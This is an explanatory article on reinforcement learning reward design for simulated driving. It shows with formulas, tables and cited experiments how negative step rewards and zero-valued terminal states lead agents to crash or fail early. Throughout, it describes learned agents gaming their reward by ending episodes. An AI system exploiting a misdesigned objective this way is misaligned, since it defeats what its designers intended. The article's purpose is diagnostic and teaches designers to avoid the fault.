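# Driving agents that crash early to escape negative step rewards

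## What the failure is and the reinforcement learning behind it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total score. Researchers use it to train simulated cars to keep a lane, follow traffic or cross an intersection. Because the algorithm only increases the score, a poorly chosen scoring rule can make crashing the highest-scoring action.

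In *Reward Redesign*, a project page about a car on a simulated ring road, the car loses 0.5 points at every time step and 1 point if it collides, which ends the drive. It loses 2,500 points over a full drive of 5,000 steps, but only 2.5 if it hits the nearest vehicle after three steps. No careful way of driving comes close to that score, so a learning algorithm that works well will find the collision. *Reward Redesign* reports that the agent learned to collide early.

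### The basic terms

The agent is the program that controls the car. At each time step, often a tenth of a second in driving simulators, it receives a description of the situation (the state) and selects an action, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. The state might include the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead or a camera image. The agent selects actions according to a rule called the policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a critique of published scoring rules for driving, defines the policy as a map from each state to a probability for each action. Training changes the policy but not the road, the car or the scoring rule.

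An episode is one drive, from the starting position to whatever ends it. The reward is the number given for a single step, which here is −0.5, or −1 for the collision. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, which the algorithm is designed to increase. For the car above, the return is −2,500 for the full drive and −2.5 for the quick crash.

In practice most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step that it lies in the future, so that the return becomes

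G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Of the ten driving studies whose settings Knox and colleagues collected, eight used or probably used γ = 0.99. At that value, a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one, and an endless run of −0.5 step rewards adds up to −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50. Discounting therefore shrinks the advantage of crashing at once over driving on from about 2,500 points to 49.

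The value function estimates the return the agent will collect from a given state under its current policy. Suppose the policy avoids every crash it can. With γ = 0.99, the correct estimate is about −50 for a car cruising at a safe distance and −1 for a car about to hit the one in front, when the collision is already unavoidable, so the more dangerous state has the higher value.

An episode can end by termination or by truncation. Termination is an event in the task itself, such as a collision or an arrival, after which no reward counts. Truncation cuts the episode off for practical reasons, usually a time limit, although the task would have continued. The distinction matters because many algorithms learn before a drive finishes, by adding the reward of one step to γ times the value estimate of the next state. This is called bootstrapping. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated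 Step API*, which describes a common programming interface for reinforcement learning, explains that terminal states, but not truncated ones, have a value of zero. The Foundation found many programs that treated the two alike.

For the car, the collision step has a value of −1 + 0 = −1. The last step before the time limit has a value of −0.5 + 0.99 × (−50), or about −50, if the software handles the truncation correctly. When every state on the road has a negative value, the zero assigned to the state after a crash is the highest value the agent can reach.

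### What driving rewards contain and what ends a drive

Real driving rewards usually have more parts. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The most frequent reward terms include a penalty for collisions, a term for speed and a penalty for distance from the centre of the lane. Many papers also reward reaching the goal and pointing the car along the road, or penalise large steering movements. Rarer terms cover jerk, hard braking, red lights and time. One paper penalises every regular time step, while another gives a small bonus for every step without a collision.

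Collision penalties and goal rewards are sparse, arriving at most once in a drive. Terms for speed, lane position, heading and steering are dense. They arrive at every step, so even a small one adds up over a long drive. This makes the size of a collision penalty hard to interpret by itself. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and note that a penalty set by hand depends heavily on the magnitude of the other terms.

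Some designers keep the list short. Most tasks in highway-env, a collection of simulated driving tasks, combine only speed and collisions. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of its documentation, gives the usual form as

R = a(v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b · collision

where v is the car's speed, v_min and v_max are its limits, and a and b set the weight of each part. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead rewards lane centring and heading, and overwrites the total with a penalty if the car collides. Its episodes end within 2 metres of the goal, at a collision or after 600 seconds.

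Those three endings are typical. Delavari and colleagues also list straying too far from the intended path (often by 2 or 3 metres), breaking a traffic rule, and failing to move for too long (for example, 30 to 60 seconds). Time limits run from 8 seconds for crossing an intersection to 300 seconds for a whole route. In a few papers, an episode ends once the agent has accumulated a large negative reward.

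Each of these rules gives the agent a possible way out of a drive that loses points, and some carry a smaller penalty than a collision. In one urban driving reward that Knox and colleagues transcribe, the penalty is 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane, and both end the episode. If the agent gains anything by ending the drive, it gains more by leaving the lane than by crashing. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aradi, 2020) describes designs that end the episode before any accident, once the car's angle to the track is too steep or it comes too close to another vehicle. This speeds up training because the agent receives the failure signal sooner, but Aradi warns that such rules need care. An agent that steadily loses points could use them to end the drive with a sharp swerve.

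### How an ordinary step comes to cost reward

A step is ordinary if the car neither crashes nor arrives. If the reward terms for an ordinary step add up to less than zero, the net loss is the step cost, c. For the car in the opening example, c = 0.5.

The simplest source of negative step rewards is a time penalty. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 at every 0.1-second step, and another 0.1 whenever the car changes speed. A study of intersections with blocked views subtracts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step. Designers add these penalties to encourage faster trips, since a reward for arrival alone, without discounting, gives slow and fast trips the same score. Some papers penalize standing still instead.

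Whether a time penalty does harm depends on the size of the crash penalty. In the transcription by Knox and colleagues, LeTS-Drive loses 120 points for two minutes of waiting and at least 500 for a collision. In the intersection task, the agent loses 3 points for a minute and 10 for a collision. In both cases, the time penalty stays well below the collision penalty within the time allowed. Abouelazm and colleagues, citing Knox and colleagues, describe a case where an obstacle blocks the road and the agent might drive into it because a long wait would lose more points than the collision. They infer this from the reward values rather than from the behavior of a trained agent.

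A reward can also be almost always negative even without a time penalty. Control engineers commonly state a task as an error to minimise, such as the difference between actual and desired speed. Negating the error gives a reward that is zero only when the car drives perfectly and negative otherwise. The ring-road reward has this form, with squared errors in speed and spacing and a squared acceleration. So does the reward for the parking task in highway-env, which is the negative of a weighted distance between the car's current and desired states, minus a collision term. The distance covers position, velocity and heading, so a car parked almost correctly still receives a small negative reward at every step.

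Better driving reduces this kind of step penalty but never turns it into a positive reward. Traffic can keep the penalty large even for a good driver. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that designers often base the target speed on the speed limit and ignore traffic density and weather. A car that queues properly behind a slow lorry then loses reward for driving below the target speed.

Other rewards are positive for a good driver and negative for a bad one. A reward by Toromanoff and colleagues, again in Knox and colleagues' transcription, adds three parts:

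- a speed term from 0 to 1, which falls as the car departs from the desired speed;
- half of a position term from −1 to 0, which reaches −1 at 2 metres from the ideal path;
- half of a heading term from −1 to 0, which on a straight road reaches −1 at 10 degrees.

A car that does everything right earns a reward of 1 per step. Suppose an agent early in training drives at 10 km/h where the desired speed is 40 km/h, sits 1.5 metres off the path and points 5 degrees away from it. Its terms for speed, position and heading add up to 0.25 − 0.375 − 0.25 = −0.375 per step. Ending the episode carries a penalty of 1, so three more steps of such driving, which total −1.125, lose more than a crash does.

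A racing reward by Jaritz and colleagues can change sign in a similar way. It multiplies the car's speed along the road by cos α − d, where α is the angle between car and lane and d is the distance from the middle of the road. Once d exceeds cos α, the reward is negative, and a faster car loses more. There is no crash penalty, and leaving the road ends the episode, but Jaritz and colleagues reported that the cars always tried to stay in the centre of the track. This suggests that a reward can punish bad driving at every step without teaching the car to leave the road.

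In all these cases, the sign of the total reward matters, and one negative term does not determine it. The urban reward with the 10-point collision penalty also subtracts 0.1 per step, with the stated purpose of making the car reach its goal quickly. But it adds min(v, 10 − v) for a speed of v metres per second, so a car that drives straight ahead at 5 metres per second receives a net 4.9 per step. Any steady speed between 0.1 and 9.9 metres per second is enough to offset the step penalty. The same car stopped at a red light receives −0.1 per step, but the reward from later driving can outweigh the loss from a short wait, so the comparison with a crash has to cover the whole remaining drive.

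Adding a constant to the reward can also cancel a penalty. Huegle and colleagues subtract the relative error in speed but add 1 at every step, so a car at half its desired speed earns 0.5 and a stationary one earns 0. Their task also has no termination, so even if some rewards were still negative, a crash could not cut them short.

### What counts as an early-crash policy

An early-crash policy is a driving policy that has learned to collide or leave the road because ending the episode scores better than continuing. Training made the actions that led to the crash more likely because the crash improved the return.

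Many crashes during training happen because a new policy acts almost at random and cannot yet control the car. If driving on would have scored better, each of these crashes lowers the return, and successful training makes them rarer. If the policy is instead learning to crash early to escape step penalties, successful training makes the crash more reliable and, under a constant step cost, earlier. A log of short episodes from a single point in training is consistent with either cause.

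A car may also crash because its reward makes speed worth the risk. Knox and colleagues imagined a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and compared it with a car that stays parked. They presume that people would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could make the comparison, seven gave the higher score to the car that crashed. They also estimated that none of the nine required the car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver for driving to score higher than staying parked.

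These are serious faults, but they do not show that the crash itself improved the score. A car that earns reward for progress can outscore a parked one because of the distance it covers before the collision, though it would have scored higher still by arriving. The test is to compare the agent's score with what it would have scored if it had avoided the collision and continued driving as well as it could. The crash was an escape from further negative rewards if continuing would have lowered the score, and a mistake or the result of a gamble if continuing would have raised it.

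Whether crashing early increases an agent's return can depend on how well it drives, because poor driving can make the step rewards negative. Under the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, the beginner receives −0.375 per step and gains by ending the episode at once, while a competent driver on the same road receives up to 1 per step and would lose those future rewards by crashing.

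## When crashing scores higher than driving

### A drive with no destination

The comparison between crashing and driving on is simplest for a car that loses the same amount at every step. Let c be the step cost and P the crash penalty, and suppose the car drives for k steps and crashes on the next one. It loses c at each of those k steps and then P. With discounting, this adds up to a return of

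−c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) − γᵏP

For the ring-road car, with c = 0.5, P = 1, k = 3 and γ = 0.99, this comes to −2.46. Collecting the terms that contain k shows how the return depends on the timing of the crash:

−c/(1 − γ) + γᵏ · (c/(1 − γ) − P)

The term −c/(1 − γ) is the return of a car that drives forever without crashing. The rest of the expression is how much a crash changes that return. If P is below c/(1 − γ), the change is positive, so crashing scores higher than driving forever. The gain is largest when k is small, because γᵏ shrinks with every step. In that case, the highest-scoring policy is to hit the nearest obstacle as soon as possible.

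If the crash penalty P is above c/(1 − γ), every crash lowers the return, and an early crash lowers it more than a late one. The highest-scoring policy therefore avoids collisions where it can and delays those it can't avoid. If P equals c/(1 − γ), which is the break-even penalty for a drive with no destination, the return is the same whenever the car crashes, and also if it never does.

Considering a single step gives the same threshold. Delaying the crash by one step adds a step penalty of c but shrinks the crash penalty from P to γP, which saves (1 − γ)P. Waiting is worthwhile if this saving exceeds c. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, points out that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to an interest rate of 1/γ − 1, or about 1% per step at γ = 0.99. The crash penalty then resembles a debt that the car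 can postpone by taking the step penalty. The ring-road car would lose half a point for each step of delay to save a hundredth of a point.

The break-even penalty grows quickly as γ approaches 1:

| γ | Steps until a reward counts half | Break-even penalty for c = 0.1 | Break-even penalty for c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 100 | 500 |

The ring-road car's penalty of 1 is too small in every row. For c = 0.5, the threshold falls below 1 only if the discount factor is below 0.5, and an agent with a discount factor that low would ignore almost everything more than a few steps ahead. Without discounting, a drive that never ends has no finite break-even penalty. If a time limit ends the drive after T steps and later rewards don't count, the threshold is cT, or 2,500 for the 5,000-step drive with c = 0.5.

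A collision penalty can be large enough for one kind of step cost and far too small for another. The reward in *SceneFactory* (2026), a simulator for training many cars at once, subtracts 6 for a collision, 0.05 for each idle step and 0.5 for each step off the road. At γ = 0.99, the break-even penalty is 5 for a car that stays idle and 50 for one that stays off the road. Crashing therefore scores slightly lower than staying idle but much higher than staying off the road. The separate penalty of 10 for falling, tipping over or drifting more than 100 metres is also well below 50.

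These figures are based on the published weights and an assumed discount factor, and are for a car that cannot get back to the road. A car that can return within 12 steps loses less than 6 points on the way. It can then collect rewards for progress along the route and 45 points for reaching the goal, neither of which is included in the calculation so far.

### Adding a goal reward

Most driving tasks have a destination. Let the car receive a reward G when it arrives after N more steps (from here on, G stands for this goal reward and not for the return). Driving there has a return of

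−c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) + γᴺG

An immediate crash has a return of −P. Setting the two equal gives the break-even penalty for an immediate crash:

P* = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) − γᴺG

Driving scores higher than crashing if the crash penalty P is above P*. If P* is negative, the task needs no crash penalty, because even a crash without one would score lower than driving to the goal. Without discounting, the formula reduces to P* = cN − G, the total step penalties for the trip minus the reward at the end.

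Take c = 0.1, N = 200 and G = 30. At ten steps per second, this is a 20-second trip that costs 20 points and earns 30. With four common discount factors, the result is:

| γ | Discounted step costs | Discounted goal reward | Break-even penalty P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 30.0 | none needed (−10.0) |
| 0.999 | 18.1 | 24.6 | none needed (−6.4) |
| 0.99 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | almost 0 | 1.0 |

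The rewards of a successful trip add up to +10, but at γ = 0.99 its return is about −4.6. An agent with a crash penalty of 3 would therefore score higher by crashing at once, even though the road is clear and it can drive perfectly. A designer who only adds up the rewards might miss this, because the undiscounted total favors finishing the trip.

Whether crashing scores higher also depends on the car's distance from the goal. With the same numbers and γ = 0.99, driving scores higher without any crash penalty when the car is at most 137 steps away. A penalty of 3 extends this to 173 steps, and crashing scores higher beyond that. An agent that starts at different distances could therefore learn to finish short drives and crash at the start of long ones, a pattern the average crash rate would not show.

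In practice, step rewards vary, so the discounted sum of the expected step rewards replaces the first part of the formula, and P* becomes the negative of the value of driving on as well as possible. In a state where that value is −8, crashing scores higher if the crash penalty is below 8. For an imperfect driver, the relevant value is the one it can achieve, which may be much lower.

### Why discounting works in both directions

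Discounting weakens the incentive to crash by shrinking future step penalties, but strengthens it by shrinking the reward for reaching a distant goal. The goal reward loses a larger share of its value because it arrives at the end of the trip, while the step penalties are spread throughout.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of university lecture notes, gives the possibility that tomorrow might not come as one reason for discounting. For example, γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. On the 200-step trip, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance at every step that the drive stops. The car then has a 13% chance of reaching the goal, so the 30 points are worth about 4. On average, it receives the penalty for about 87 of the 200 steps before the drive stops or it arrives, losing 8.7 points. The agent behaves as if it will probably never arrive, although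 nothing in the simulator prevents it from arriving.

γ determines which effect is larger. As γ falls from 1 in this example, the break-even penalty rises from −10, passes zero at about γ = 0.996, and peaks at about 4.9 near γ = 0.987. It then declines as the step costs lose weight too. A designer who lowers γ slightly to stabilize training could therefore create an incentive to crash that the undiscounted task did not have.

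Lowering γ to 0.9 makes the crash easier to deter, since a penalty just above 1 is enough. But the goal reward is then worth only about 0.00000002 points at the start of the trip, so the agent has almost no incentive to move towards the goal rather than stand still. Raising G instead of P is impractical at this discount factor because, without a crash penalty, G would have to be about 1.4 billion to make the trip worthwhile, compared with about 65 at γ = 0.99.

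A penalty later in the drive lowers the score for driving on, whereas a goal raises it. If the drive will end in n steps with an unavoidable penalty Q, the formula still applies with G = −Q and N = n. Crashing can then score higher than driving on, even if ordinary steps carry no penalty.

*From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) describes a driving agent trained with a learned model of its surroundings and a reward that could favour crashing. A timeout, which ends an episode if the car takes too long to make progress, carries a penalty of 10. A collision carries a penalty of 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. Without discounting, any collision below 9 metres per second has a smaller penalty than the timeout. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a timeout 100 steps away is discounted to 3.7, so a stuck car would lose less by hitting something at up to about 2.6 metres per second. More than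 229 steps before the timeout, even the slowest collision has a larger penalty than waiting.

This calculation leaves out the rewards for ordinary steps and a reward for distance and route completion, which the car receives however the episode ends. The second reward gives a stuck car more incentive to crash, since the reward is discounted less if the episode ends sooner, but it gives a car that can still move forward a reason to continue.

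The same design sets a penalty of 20 to 25 for leaving the lane, so a slow collision has the smallest penalty of the three ways to fail. A designer checking this reward has to compare driving on with whichever available ending has the smallest penalty, because there is no single "crash penalty".

### The length of a step

The formulas measure time in steps, not seconds, so changing the length of a step can change which policy scores highest, even if the road, the car and the reward code stay the same.

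Suppose the 200-step trip uses steps of 0.1 seconds, and a developer shortens them to 0.05 seconds for smoother control, so the trip takes 400 steps. If the code still subtracts 0.1 per step, the car loses twice as much reward per second. If γ is still 0.99, a reward is worth half as much after 3.5 seconds instead of 7. Both changes make driving less attractive, and the break-even crash penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.3, so a penalty of 6 is no longer enough to deter crashing.

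To keep the task the same, the developer has to halve the step cost and replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. In general, a step that is m times as long needs a cost of about mc and a discount factor of γᵐ.

Action repeat changes the same quantities in the other direction. With this technique, the agent selects an action only once every few simulator steps, and the simulator repeats it in between. If the agent decides once every four steps and receives the sum of their rewards, the cost per decision is 0.4 and the trip takes 50 decisions. If γ stays at 0.99 per decision, a reward now counts half after 28 seconds, and the goal regains most of its weight:

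| Version of the same 20-second trip | c per decision | N | γ per decision | Break-even penalty P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-second steps | 0.1 | 200 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.05-second steps, nothing else changed | 0.1 | 400 | 0.99 | 9.3 |
| 0.05-second steps, cost halved | 0.05 | 400 | 0.99 | 4.4 |
| 0.05-second steps, cost and γ adjusted | 0.05 | 400 | 0.995 | 4.6 |
| 0.1-second steps, each action repeated four times | 0.4 | 50 | 0.99 | none needed (−2.4) |

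Repeating actions removes the incentive to crash in this example because the trip ends in a large reward. It would make the problem worse on a drive with no destination. The break-even penalty c/(1 − γ) would rise from 10 to 40 because the agent would take into account four times as much negative reward from future steps.

Published descriptions do not always contain enough information for this conversion. In one highway study whose reward Knox and colleagues transcribed, a time step is one frame of a simulator built with the Unity game engine, γ is 0.99 and the penalty for a collision is 10. The study's first author did not know how much simulated time a frame represents. At 60 frames per second, a reward 1.1 seconds away would count half as much as an immediate one. At 10 frames per second, the same would be true of a reward 6.9 seconds away. The same reward function would therefore define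 quite different driving tasks at the two frame rates.

### The grid world with two exits

In the standard textbook example of this effect, from the chapter in Russell and Norvig's third edition, an agent moves around a grid of four columns and three rows. A wall blocks one square. Two squares in the right-hand column are exits, one worth +1 and the one below it worth −1. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and can try to move up, down, left or right.

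A move succeeds with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 each, the agent slips to the left or right of the intended direction, and if it hits a wall it stays where it is. It receives the same reward R in every square that is not an exit, and the chapter adds up the rewards without discounting. The authors then ask how the best policy changes with R:

| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
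| above 0 | avoid both exits and collect rewards forever |
| between −0.0221 and 0 | reach the good exit while taking no risk of falling into the bad one |
| −0.04 | take the long way round to the good exit, with a small remaining risk |
| between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | take the shortest route to the good exit and accept the risk |
| below −1.6284 | go to the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

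Only the last row corresponds to an early-crash policy. When R is between −0.4278 and −0.0850, some agents fall into the bad exit while taking a shortcut past it, but they would have scored higher by avoiding it. A moderate step penalty therefore makes the agent take more risks, and only a much larger one makes failure the best outcome. For a car, this could mean driving through narrower gaps and braking later.

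The threshold of −1.6284 appears to be slightly off, since the chapter's own rules give about −1.65. The best move changes last in the square directly to the left of the bad exit. From there, an agent that heads for the good exit takes 2.33 moves on average and receives an average exit reward of 0.75, since it sometimes slips into the bad exit. An agent that heads for the bad exit takes 1.38 moves on average and receives an average of −0.82. Heading for the bad exit therefore saves 0.95 moves but loses 1.57 points of exit reward, so the two policies break even at a step cost of 1.57/0.95, or about 1.65.

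The difference of 0.02 might explain why Gao's notes reproduce the threshold of −1.6284 but show the agent in this square moving towards the good exit. Gao comments that the bad exit is closer but the good one is better on average. The good exit is better for a step reward between −1.65 and −1.6284, but not for a harsher one. At R = −2, heading for the bad exit scores −3.57 and heading for the good exit scores −3.90.

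In the grid world, the step cost has to be large before the agent prefers the bad exit, because the good exit is only about one move further away. On a road, an obstacle may be three steps away and the destination 200. Without discounting, an immediate crash scores higher than completing the trip if the step cost c is greater than (G + P)/N, where G is the goal reward, P is the crash penalty and N is the number of steps left. With a goal reward of 30, a crash penalty of 10 and 200 steps left, that threshold is 0.2. The grid-world threshold therefore can't be used to choose a safe step cost for driving.

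Some versions of the example attach the reward to the move instead of the square, so the final move earns +1 or −1 with no step cost. Hahsler's *MDP*, a course page with code for the grid, uses this version. At a step reward of −0.04, the values of its squares are 0.04 higher than in the original because each successful escape includes one fewer step cost. The best moves stay the same because every policy that eventually reaches an exit gains the same amount.

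In Hahsler's code, a randomly generated policy never reached either exit from the start square in 1,000 simulated runs. It scored −4 each time, for 100 moves at −0.04 each. Walking straight to the bad exit without slipping would have scored about −1.2, so the bad exit is better for an agent that can only wander, even at a step cost that makes a competent agent avoid it.

### A theorem about negative rewards

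In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a more general result about idealized agents that choose actions to maximize expected future reward in any environment. Their simplest agent, AIμ, knows exactly how its environment works, so nothing it does results from poor learning.

In Martin and colleagues' model, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions. If an action leads to certain death, the probabilities add up to 0. There are then no future rewards to add up, so the action's value is zero.

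The theorem holds because a fatal action has a value of zero. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a value below zero, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. If all rewards are zero or positive, AIμ avoids certain death as long as some action has a positive value.

The proof depends on the assumption that death has a value of zero. Martin and colleagues show that their definition of death is equivalent to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of zero at every step. That zero stays fixed when a designer changes the other rewards, so death is the worst possible outcome when those rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best when they are between −1 and 0. If the agent could never die, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change its choices, because every policy would lose the same amount. When the agent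 can die, policies that keep it alive longer lose more.

The highway reward that Knox and colleagues transcribed has a speed term of (v − 40)/40 for speeds between 40 and 80 km/h, so a car at 60 km/h receives 0.5 per step. A designer could instead measure the shortfall from the top speed, with (v − 80)/40. The difference in reward between any two speeds would be the same, but the car at 60 km/h would receive −0.5. With γ = 0.99, a collision penalty of 10 and no reward for finishing the track, a car holding that speed would score higher by crashing whenever it was more than 22 steps from the end. Under the original formula, a car that crashed would lose 10 points and all the positive rewards still to come.

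Driving simulators use the same assumption when they give terminal states a value of zero. *SceneFactory* moves a car out of the scene after a collision and sets its later step rewards to zero. In Hahsler's code, the reward is zero once the agent is in an exit. The zero value is a modelling choice. Martin and colleagues note that a designer can add an explicit death state with a different reward, which changes the value of dying and thus the agent's behaviour.

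The theorem covers a narrower case than most driving tasks. Its fatal action carries no penalty and there is no goal, so P = 0 in the break-even formula and any step penalty above zero exceeds the threshold. With a crash penalty, the value of crashing is −P instead of 0, and the designer has to compare it with the value of driving on. The theorem also requires every reward to be negative, which excludes tasks with a positive goal reward. It covers only actions that are certain to be fatal, while a real manoeuvre may only make a collision more likely.

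Martin and colleagues also caution that practical agents may behave differently from the idealized ones, which no computer could run. The difference is especially large for AIXI, the idealized agent that has to learn how its environment works. AIXI lives only once, so it never gathers evidence of its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, and its estimate of the chance of dying tends towards zero along the path it follows. A simulated car, by contrast, starts a new episode after every crash, so its learning algorithm can record the score of each episode and compare a quick collision directly with a long drive.

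## Why a learner can settle on crashing although good driving scores higher

### The comparison with the agent's present driving

An agent can learn to crash even when good driving earns a higher score. A designer can use the break-even penalty to check whether the best possible driving scores higher than a crash. The learning algorithm, however, compares a crash only with the drives the agent can currently manage, and early in training most of those fail.

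Suppose a car is 60 steps from its goal. It receives 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for crashing. It also loses 0.1 per step, as in the urban driving reward that Knox and colleagues transcribed, and there is no discounting. A successful drive scores 10 − 6 = +4. A drive that crashes halfway scores −3 − 5 = −8, and an immediate crash scores −5.

For a competent driver, crashing at once is nine points worse than driving. Now let a beginner reach the goal in a share p of its drives and crash halfway in the rest. Its average score is

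4p − 8(1 − p) = 12p − 8

Trying to drive scores higher on average than the −5 for an immediate crash only once the agent succeeds in more than 25% of its drives. Compared with crashing at once, each success gains nine points and each failure loses three, so one success offsets three failures.

The threshold success rate depends on how long the failed drives last. If they end after 10 steps, the agent needs a success rate of only 10%, but if they end after 50 steps, it needs 36%. An agent that learns to stay on the road longer but doesn't arrive more often therefore loses reward, although most people would call this progress.

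A second model makes the trap easier to see. Let the car have the same chance of crashing at every step:

| Chance of a crash per step | Drives that reach the goal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −5.0 |
| 10% | 0.2% | −5.9 |
| 6% | 2% | −6.2 |
| 3% | 16% | −5.3 |
| 2% | 30% | −4.0 |
| 1% | 55% | −1.3 |
| 0% | 100% | +4.0 |

The score is lowest at a crash chance of about 6% per step. If an algorithm improves the policy through small changes, a car that starts at 3% would become more careful, but one that starts at 10% would learn to crash sooner, because being slightly more careful would lower its score. The highway-env documentation warns about this risk. A real policy can improve in many more ways than by changing a single crash rate (it could master one bend first, for example), so the table shows how a learner can get stuck but doesn't predict how a training run will end.

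### What the learning update does with a crash

An algorithm that uses bootstrapping corrects its value estimates after every step by comparing them with a target. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, writes this target as

y = r + γV(s′) if the episode continues

y = r if the next state ends the episode

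where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and V is the value estimate. The second line sets V(s′) to zero, because the agent collects no data from after the end of an episode.

Take an agent that reaches the goal in 10% of its drives and crashes halfway in the rest. The correct value estimate at the start is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.8. An update then works as follows:

1. The agent tries an action. If it drives on, it receives −0.1 and reaches a state with an estimated value of −6.7. If it hits an obstacle, it receives −5 and the episode ends.
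2. The algorithm calculates the target, which is −0.1 − 6.7 = −6.8 for driving on and −5 + 0 = −5 for the collision.
3. It subtracts the old estimate of −6.8 from the target. The difference is 0 for driving on and +1.8 for the collision.
4. It moves the value estimate some way towards the target and uses the difference to adjust the policy.

In a policy-gradient method, which changes the probabilities of actions directly, the adjustment in the last step is

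θ ← θ + η · (y − V(s)) · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters and η the size of the adjustment. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive difference makes the action more likely, and a negative one less likely. The collision becomes more likely despite its penalty of 5 because the zero that follows it is 6.7 points higher than the estimate for driving on.

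As early crashes become more common, the learner's estimate of its score from the start rises towards −5. Another early crash then matches the estimate and changes little. An attempt to drive the whole route scores nine points above the estimate if the car arrives and three points below it if the car crashes halfway. If 10% of these attempts succeed, they average 1.8 points below the estimate, so the algorithm makes them rarer.

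Q-learning, another common method, estimates a value for each action and uses the highest estimate for the next state in its target. It can therefore learn more from a rare success, because it compares crashing with the best driving it has found rather than with the average drive. But an agent that has hardly ever reached the goal has little data on which to base its estimates.

When ordinary driving has a positive value, the zero value assigned after a crash discourages crashing instead. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car with a reward for speed. In simulation, the value was about 26 far from any collision, and the usual target dropped to almost zero just before one. They call this drop a hidden collision penalty because the reward function doesn't contain it.

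Software can also distort learning if it assigns zero future value when an episode reaches its time limit. *Formula RL* (2021) compared two targets for the last step before the limit in a racing simulator: the reward alone, and the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Training reached a higher maximum reward when the target included the estimated value.

### Experiments on the zero after termination

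Kobayashi tested the effect on a simulated double pendulum, which a controller has to keep upright. The original reward is positive, with a maximum of 10 per step. Subtracting 10 makes the reward negative or zero at every step. Kobayashi trained 12 agents in each condition for 2,000 episodes and measured their performance on the original scale:

| Algorithm and value after termination | Mean return, positive rewards | Mean return, negative rewards |
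|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient method, zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 |
| Policy-gradient method, deliberately low estimate | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 |
| Soft actor-critic method, zero | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| Soft actor-critic method, deliberately low estimate | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |

An upright pendulum collects 35 points in about four steps, so with both algorithms, the agents with the zero and negative rewards let it fall almost immediately. Replacing the zero with a lower estimate prevented this in most cases.

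Kobayashi then repeated the test on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing in a synchronized way, and its reward was always negative. An episode ended in failure if a motor drew too much current, but the reward contained no penalty for this. In three trials with the zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible.

These results show that an agent can learn to fail because of the zero, but they probably don't show that the agents missed a higher-scoring policy. Falling early was probably the best policy under the shifted reward, because a fall ends the episode, as in the theorem by Martin and colleagues. Kobayashi assumes instead that subtracting 10 leaves the best policy unchanged.

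*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested agents that could move back and forth between two states until time ran out, or enter a third state that ended the episode. Every step earned +1, so continuing was better. The agents didn't receive this reward and had to infer one from an expert's demonstrations, using an imitation-learning method called GAIL. One implementation of GAIL learned to end the episode early. Two others had the opposite bias and kept going in a version of the task where every step earned −1.

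Freire and colleagues trace such biases to implementations that give terminal states a value of zero, whatever the sign of the inferred reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) had already proposed fixing this in imitation learning by also inferring a reward for the absorbing state.

### Why the agent has trouble leaving the policy

An early-crash policy limits the data that could correct it. If the car crashes after three steps, 300,000 steps of training contain 100,000 drives but no data from the remaining 57 steps of the road. The value estimates for that part of the road still reflect the agent's early, poor driving, or are guesses based on other states. The agent can't raise them by steering better near the goal, because it never gets there.

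Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, measured how much this loss of data can matter. They trained simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal among obstacles, with 10 points for success, −10 for a collision and a reward for progress. In the standard setup, every collision moved the robot to a new scene, while in the alternative it could continue in the same scene until a second collision. The target for a collision was still the reward alone, with future value counted as zero, but the agent collected more data from difficult spots.

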